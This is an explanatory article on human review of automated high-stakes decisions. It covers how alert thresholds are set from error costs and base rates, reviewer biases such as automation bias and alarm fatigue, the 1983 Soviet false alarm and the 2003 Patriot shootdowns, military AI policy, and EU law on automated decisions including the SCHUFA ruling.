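# Human review of high-stakes AI decisions and the setting of alert thresholds

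## What a human reviewer does and how an alert threshold works

In human review of AI decisions, a person called the reviewer checks what an automated system produces, either before it affects anyone or soon afterwards. Banks do this with suspicious payments, hospitals with patients who may be getting worse, and police forces with faces that resemble someone on a watchlist. In most of these settings, a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as dangerous and safe, gives each case a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert, returns a match or blocks an action. The reviewer then checks the result, and going against the system's output is called an override.

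### In, on and out of the loop

When a bank uses software to screen card payments for fraud, a human is in the loop if the software can only propose refusing a payment and a clerk must approve the refusal before it takes effect. The human is on the loop if the software refuses payments by itself while a clerk watches and can release any of them. The human is out of the loop if the software refuses payments and nobody monitors it.

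Usage varies a little. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* also include a "human-in-command" approach. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), from Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, describes a human "over the loop", such as a driver who follows a GPS route but can take over when something unexpected comes up. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price define a human in the loop more widely, as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people whom others would place on the loop. They deliberately don't require the person to be effective, because many laws put someone in the loop without checking whether that person can do the job.

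Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe. A clerk who approves every refusal without reading it is in the loop but provides no effective oversight by this standard.

### Reasons for keeping a person

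Software is fast and often more accurate than the people it replaces, so there needs to be a reason to keep a human reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine, including some that are not very noble, such as protecting jobs and showing that somebody has done something. Four matter most when the stakes are high.

A human reviewer may have information that the software lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct it.

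People may also cope better than a classifier with situations unlike anything in its training data, the past examples it learned from. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A driver watching the road can see a truck, but needs time to react. The EDPS warns against assuming that software will hand over control when it can't handle a case, since many systems have no way to do so.

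Human review can also provide accountability. Somebody should be answerable for a decision that takes away a person's liberty or income, and a reviewer with enough power, information and time can fairly take that responsibility. Without those things, the reviewer becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a system that others designed fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

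Finally, the affected person may want a chance to be heard. Some people hold that letting software alone make a serious decision about a person treats that person as an object, whatever the result. Crootof and colleagues find it easier to accept a weaker version, that the reviewer matters because they can listen to the person's particular circumstances, give reasons and change the outcome. Under that version, a reviewer with no authority to change the outcome does not serve this purpose.

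Accountability and giving people a hearing can justify having a human reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve accuracy. The argument that reviewers do improve accuracy is weaker. Sterz and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that organisations often buy these systems to overcome the imperfections of human experts, then appoint the same experts as overseers. *Human oversight of AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines a hospital where the software diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and doctors manage 80%. A doctor who replaced every diagnosis he disagreed with would lower the hospital's accuracy to 80%. He helps only if he can identify the cases where the software is wrong and he is right. Operators have caught systems' errors in documented cases, but In-Mind reports that people and AI together rarely beat the AI alone. European law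 nonetheless requires human oversight for many high-risk systems.

### Where to put the threshold

A miss is a real problem that triggers no alert. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no problem. With a given classifier, a lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and a higher threshold does the opposite. For example, lowering a skin-cancer classifier's threshold to flag more dangerous lesions will usually flag more harmless ones too. Only better information or a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

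The choice therefore depends on how bad each error is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule, which is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is a real problem, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An alert is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. Staying silent is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Alerting is cheaper when

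(1 − p) × C_fa < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_fa to both sides gives C_fa < p × (C_fa + C_miss), and so the rule is to alert when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, so it is right to raise an alert about a case that is very probably harmless.

Many programs start with a threshold of 50%. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* that this default is most likely wrong for the task at hand. It gives the example of loans where accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. With those costs, a bank should treat an applicant as a bad risk if the probability of that is above about 17%. The formula is easy, but people make mistakes in the costs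 they put into it. Elkan had criticised this same cost table years earlier because it puts the cost of rejecting a good borrower at 1 and of rejecting a bad one at 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same either way, since it lends no money.

Elkan also gives a version for card payments in which the costs depend on the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one costs it $20 by annoying the customer, approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. By the same comparison, the bank should refuse a $20 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 34%. The threshold for a $1,000 payment is just under 4%, so a single threshold for all payments would be too strict for small ones or too lax for large ones.

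All of this assumes that the score is a true probability, and often it isn't. One common reason is that the base rate, the share of all cases that are real problems, differs between training and use. Suppose the bank's engineers train their classifier on a set of payments, half of them fraudulent, so that it has plenty of fraud to learn from. They then run it on live payments, of which one in a thousand is fraudulent. In the training set, where fraudulent and honest payments were equally common, a score of 90% meant odds of nine to one in favor of fraud. Among live payments, honest ones outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction. Without it, the bank would treat this payment as 90% likely to be fraud, when its true probability is below the 1% threshold.

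### What a low base rate does to the alerts

An invented example shows how much the base rate matters even when the scores are fine. Suppose the bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The software detects 90% of the fraudulent payments (its sensitivity) and also flags 5% of the legitimate ones (its false-alarm rate).

The software detects 90 of the 100 frauds and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 honest payments, which adds 4,995 false alarms. Of the 5,085 alerts, only 90, or 1.8%, are real. This share is called the positive predictive value. It is this low, even for a classifier that sounds good, because honest payments far outnumber frauds.

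Now add a clerk who reviews the alerts, confirming 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones.

| | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Honest payments refused | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Software, then clerk | 72 | 28 | about 500 | 12.6% |

The clerk spares about 4,500 honest customers but lets through 18 frauds that the software had caught. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, this is a large improvement, even after allowing something for the clerk's wages. The gains and losses are equal at a ratio of about 250 to one, since 4,500 divided by 18 is 250. Above that ratio, the bank would do better to refuse every flagged payment without review.

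Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rough real-world comparison. Without human involvement, its MIDAS software accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking their tax refunds and wages if they did not answer. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The positive predictive value was therefore 7% without a reviewer and 56% with one, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The figures also leave out any real frauds that MIDAS failed to flag.

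### Reviewing the alerts or reviewing everything

The clerk in the example never sees the 10 frauds that the software missed, because they are among the 94,915 payments that raised no alert. However skilled the clerk is, the bank can stop at most 90 frauds this way, and fewer if the clerk dismisses any real ones as false alarms. A reviewer who sees only alerts can remove false alarms, but must examine every case to be able to find the misses as well.

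Examining every case takes more of the clerk's time, though, and also adds false alarms. If the same clerk reads all the unflagged payments too, with the same 80% and 10% rates, the clerk finds on average 8 of the 10 missed frauds but also refuses about 9,500 more honest payments. That is worthwhile only if missing a fraud does nearly 1,200 times as much harm as refusing an honest payment. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that frauds the software missed are no harder than average for a person to spot. Reading everything makes most sense where the reviewer raises very few false alarms, or where a professional has to look at each case anyway.

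Organisations with too many cases for full review sometimes check a sample instead. The EDPS accepts this as practical but notes that reviewers then find errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and can miss errors outside the sample. Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged payments would contain an average of 0.1 frauds, so the bank would usually find none and might wrongly conclude that there were none to find. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which makes reviewers more likely to find errors.

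The reviewer also has limited control over how many alerts arrive. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors performance over many cases and recalibrates or retrains the system. Moving the threshold is systemic oversight. A clerk who notices that nearly all the alerts are false, or that they have become less reliable as customers' habits change, can usually only report this and hope that the person responsible acts on it.

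### The reviewer is a detector too

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose describing reviewers like the clerk with signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with judgements from uncertain evidence. Each alert leaves the clerk with some impression of how suspicious the payment is. Real frauds look more suspicious on average, but many honest payments look odd and some frauds look ordinary. The clerk therefore needs a personal threshold, as the software does, and the clerk's 80% and 10% can change with that threshold.

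Two separate things then determine how the clerk performs. Langer and colleagues call them sensitivity, here meaning how well a person can tell the system's errors from its correct outputs (a broader sense than the share of problems detected), and response bias, meaning how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from real and false alerts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres measures how well the clerk can tell them apart:

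d′ = z(share of real alerts confirmed) − z(share of false alerts confirmed)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the clerk, the formula gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. Now suppose the clerk becomes more willing to confirm alerts, and confirms 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. The formula then gives 1.28 − (−0.84), which is again 2.12. The clerk is no better at telling fraud from honest payments, but the bank now stops 81 frauds instead of 72 and refuses 999 honest payments instead of about 500.

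If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the clerk who is more willing to confirm fraud is the better one. A sensible person asked to confirm a fraud will tend to ask whether it is probably a fraud, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. The bank had good reasons to set its software's threshold at 1%, and a clerk who uses 50% undoes that decision. Telling reviewers how bad each error is may help more than training them to examine cases more closely.

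How well a reviewer tells correct decisions from incorrect ones can also depend on three things that Gaube and colleagues ask about: whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether the reviewer interprets it correctly. A clerk who sees the card's recent history has a better chance of being right than one who sees only a score. When reviewers look for unfairness, somebody must also choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues discuss this difficulty at length.

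Employers often change the reviewer's threshold unintentionally. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it. The EDPS reports that advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. An adviser in that position might recognise an error and still not correct it.

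### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants and describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, as when a clerk refuses a legitimate payment because the screen shows red. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared.

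A 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes found this bias in experts. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with more experience. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti discuss found that the bias grows when an output is hard to verify, and that an accurate system can make it worse because people who see few errors stop looking for them.

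Evidence is mixed on whether explanations, a popular remedy, improve reviewers' decisions. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations reduced the accuracy of the clinicians' choices. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve decisions and that getting people to verify outputs for themselves works better. Where time allows, reviewers can do this by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's output.

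Alarm fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts among people who receive many false or trivial ones. It makes reviewers more likely to dismiss alerts. In the fraud example, only about one alert in 56 is real, so a clerk who dismissed them all unread would be right more than 98% of the time but would stop no fraud. For the same reason, the rate at which reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how carefully they work. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement, but the rate alone can't show whether they were.

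The cost rule does not account for alarm fatigue, which affects both hospitals and users of coding agents. It treats each alert separately, but a reviewer tired by earlier alerts pays less attention to the next one. Suppose the 5,085 alerts wear the clerk down until he confirms only half of the real ones. The bank then stops 45 frauds. On the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a stricter threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still flag about 73 frauds, along with 999 honest payments. If this shorter list kept the clerk attentive enough to confirm 80% of the real alerts, the bank would stop 58 frauds, more than it did with the more sensitive setting.

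Even with a short list, reviewers can miss failures, because vigilance also declines when failures are rare. The EDPS calls this decline well documented among people who supervise automated systems. Airport security partly addresses it with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons and other threats into the X-ray images of bags at unpredictable moments. Screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them, and they learn immediately when they have missed one.

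## Missile warnings: the 1983 Soviet false alarm and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Real missile attacks almost never happen, but missing one or acting on a false alarm can kill people, and the person reviewing a warning may have a minute or less to decide. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a warning of nuclear attack. In 2003 American crews in Iraq trusted two wrong classifications by their Patriot air-defence system and shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

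### The night of 26 September 1983

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave the country's leaders at most 15 minutes to respond. The Soviet Union had recently deployed the Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch, to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow where officers checked the satellites' warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning centre. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean passenger jet three weeks before the false alarm, and Soviet leaders worried that a coming NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an invasion.

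*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the 1983 false alarm. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded, and the computer showed a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov later recalled that officers of the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military, called him for information, so the warnings may have gone to them automatically. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived.

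Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on duty viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally kept reflected sunlight out of its infrared sensors. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight into the sensors, producing flashes as bright as the hot gas from a missile's engine. Forden and colleagues offer this as a well-supported guess. The broadcaster RFE/RL gives the same cause and adds that a program for filtering out such reflections failed. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, to watch the same fields from a different angle, so that a reflection that looked like a missile to one satellite would not look like one to the other.

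Petrov had knowledge that the computer lacked. He expected a real American first strike to be massive, and he decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. He also knew the software unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

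Many accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), add that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was weak evidence when Petrov made his decision, because the radars could detect a missile only in about the last 15 minutes of its flight. He reportedly decided after five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of a radar detection became good evidence only later, once any missiles would have come within range.

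### How much depended on Petrov

Neither Petrov nor the officers directly above him could have launched anything. At least three higher command centres, ending with the General Staff's, would have assessed the warning, and only the country's top leaders could have ordered a response. Popular accounts often overlook this and describe Petrov as the last barrier between a computer error and nuclear war.

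Soviet plans did not call for launching missiles on a warning alone, either. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it was also preparing to launch during an attack, but it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its territory. A confirmed warning could at most have led to a preliminary command readying the forces to retaliate.

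Some accounts also say that Petrov kept the alarm to himself. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) describes him recording a malfunction instead of notifying the chain of command. If the warning had already gone up automatically, his silence would not have stopped it. Petrov's contribution was an expert opinion that the warning was wrong, which still mattered because nobody knows how the General Staff would have reacted if he had confirmed an attack in such a tense month.

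It is also unclear how Petrov decided. WGBH reports that he always insisted he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic, whereas Forden and colleagues stress his reasoning about the number of missiles. Both versions depend on what he recalled years later. His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him over his paperwork. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for hardware the military had rushed into service.

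### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, which is called having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, and the human is said to be "on the loop".

The psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is far more traffic and identification is harder, so when the Army first fielded it, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for an operator to control every step, and the Army came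 to have great confidence in it. Hawley wrote a paper the next year warning about this use of automation, but it had no effect.

The Army also had reason to fear misses. In the same war, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that the software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists already had a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect operators to run the computer for so long.

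The first shootdown came on 22 March 2003. An RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because a power failure had disabled its IFF equipment without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

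The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributing causes found by the RAF's board of inquiry. Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's training taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and did not focus on identifying false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace and had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

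After this, units put their launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire until someone readied them. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot. The precaution failed on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier from central Iraq.

The accounts of this shootdown differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery identified a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

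Hawley describes a false missile track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so an available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the officer triggered the launch without realising that he was making the final decision.

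### What the inquiries concluded

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures. Central Command also decided not to discipline anyone over the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

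A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of the engagements succeeded and one probably did, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. The failures came from using a largely automatic system, designed for heavy missile attacks, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The task force recommended giving operators more control and fixing the main IFF mode, which had also performed badly in exercises.

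This is the base-rate problem again. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000, but American units fired at just 11 targets, so the two aircraft made up 18% of them. Of the ten targets they engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These figures leave out any false tracks that crews recognised in time, so they can't show how good the crews were at telling missiles from aircraft.

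Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. His article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes an Army board that criticised rote training drills and a "blind faith in technology". He blames automation bias, but traces it to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Ding traces the problem further back, to the way the military buys software. Contractors fix the design early, and operators often can't test it until major changes have become too expensive.

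After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force first stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This almost eliminated the risk of firing on another false alarm, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to get permission. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more missiles to intercept. Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before Patriot engages a target. The Army also began training crews to question Patriot's classifications, but did not make the training much longer.

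### Evidence, time and the freedom to wait

Petrov and the Patriot crews faced similar problems under very different conditions.

| | Petrov, 1983 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The small number of missiles and his knowledge of the software's faults | No IFF reply and no wider picture of the airspace | Two batteries and a command centre appeared to confirm one another |
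| Time | Perhaps 30 minutes before impact | About one minute | Very little if the missile had been real |
| Freedom to wait | Soviet forces could retaliate after an attack | The rules allowed the crew to hold fire, but training urged them to shoot early | Standby delayed a launch until the order to make launchers ready |

The most important difference between the cases is the evidence used to check the warning. Petrov's argument about the size of the attack did not depend on the satellite being right. The second check on the Tornado, an IFF query, did not depend on Patriot's classification either, but it failed because of an unrelated fault. A missing reply is poor evidence of an enemy when friendly equipment often fails to reply. In the F/A-18 case, operators treated agreement between several screens as confirmation, but the same disturbance may have affected more than one of them.

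The consequences of waiting also differed. The Soviet Union expected to be able to retaliate after a first strike, so it could wait without losing its chance to respond. A Patriot crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might have died by waiting. Suppose a false alarm kills the two people in a Tornado, and a miss kills 28, as at Dhahran. Firing then minimizes expected deaths whenever the probability that the target is hostile exceeds 2 / (2 + 28), or about 7%, so a crew could be right to fire at something that is probably friendly. This makes the crews' decisions easier to defend. It also strengthens the case for tighter criteria and better communications, which would have protected aircraft without asking crews to risk their own lives more.

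### Whether Petrov was lucky

Petrov's success may be weak evidence about human judgement in general, because another officer on that shift might have known less about the software. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, in connection with Petrov. Butler credited the world's escape from the Cold War to skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected that divine intervention had played the largest part.

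Neither superpower ever launched a nuclear attack on the other, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have had a perfect record. More examples of false alarms don't solve this problem. In 1979, as Ding recounts, training data entered American warning computers during a brief circuit failure, and US forces began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist. A faulty computer chip caused more false warnings in June 1980. Officers resolved these incidents too, which shows that people sometimes recognise false alarms, but not whether the same people would have recognised a real attack.

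In other cases human judgement has made things worse. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and the people in charge acted on those reports even though the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Ding argues that the design of the software helped to cause the crew's mistake.

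A better defence of Petrov is that he had good reasons, whatever the outcome. An officer might have put the chance of an American attack that night at 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 1,000. If the satellites were certain to detect a real attack, an alarm would mean about a 9% chance that the attack was real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually showed a small number, the chance falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the count of five missiles could matter. Any officer with the same information could have reasoned this way, so the argument doesn't depend on having an exceptional one on duty.

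Petrov had to understand what the warning meant and how the system could go wrong, which may be harder with AI. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, notes that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain that its assessment is correct.

### Military policy on human judgement

U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set one level for all weapons or require a human in the loop for every one. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts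 from this review some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, which is close to what Patriot does in automatic mode.

For about 20 years, Hawley writes, air-defence systems operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met even if this meant little more than having someone sit at the controls. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the current definitions. A US Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

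The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants after AI had identified the targets. The article was written just before a UN conference in Geneva at which governments were to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

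The United States and China have a narrower written commitment on nuclear weapons. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, the White House reported that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment does not mention the warning systems that inform that decision, and a leader who personally orders a launch could still be acting on a false alarm.

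In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi went further, at least by the American account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as first referring to "any military decisions", then saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It is unclear whether the second phrase allows autonomy in smaller actions, such as a single drone strike. Even the broader version calls only for humans to be involved, as they were in both Patriot shootdowns.

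No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement that Bessent described, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). China's account had a more general phrase about keeping AI "always under human control", quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

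## European law on human oversight of automated decisions

The American and Chinese statements on military AI call for human involvement or control without defining either. European law is more detailed and covers civilian decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a benefit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes without a person. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, will require companies to design certain systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A recent amendment delayed that requirement until at least December 2027, so for now people mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

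### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Automated film recommendations don't usually affect people significantly enough for the right to apply.

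The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, says the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The wording could also be read less strictly, as protecting people only once they object.

There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank relying on the contract exception could therefore let software refuse a loan immediately, as long as an employee reviews the refusal if the applicant asks.

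This puts a reviewer in a worse position than the fraud clerk in the first section, who at least saw every alert. People complain about unfair refusals, but hardly anyone complains about getting a loan they should have been refused. A reviewer who works only from complaints will therefore mostly correct unfair refusals, and only for people who know they can complain.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 does not apply when a person plays a real part in the decision, which gives companies a reason to separate the scoring from the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use these scores to assess applicants. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for OQ. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general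 terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to take action against SCHUFA, so OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 might not protect anyone in OQ's position. The bank could point to an employee who made the final decision, and SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied information. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that this would risk "circumventing" the article and leave a gap in legal protection. The bank also couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how it had been calculated.

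In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that this was a finding of fact about how lenders behaved. Producing the same score might not count as a decision in a market where lenders gave it less weight.

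The Court did not set a rate of agreement above which a lender is considered to draw strongly on a score. A high rate, such as that of the Spanish police officers who followed 95% of their system's recommendations, is good evidence of reliance but isn't conclusive. A lender that gathered its own evidence before refusing the same low-scoring applicants would have a better argument that it had made the decisions itself.

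The ruling left the German court to decide whether national law authorised SCHUFA's credit scoring under one of the exceptions, although the CJEU had serious doubts about the German provision. The reasoning could also apply to other suppliers, such as a company that ranks job candidates for employers who rarely look below the top ten. That company may be legally responsible for a decision even though someone at the employer signs the rejection letter.

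A 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria concerned an Austrian woman who had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

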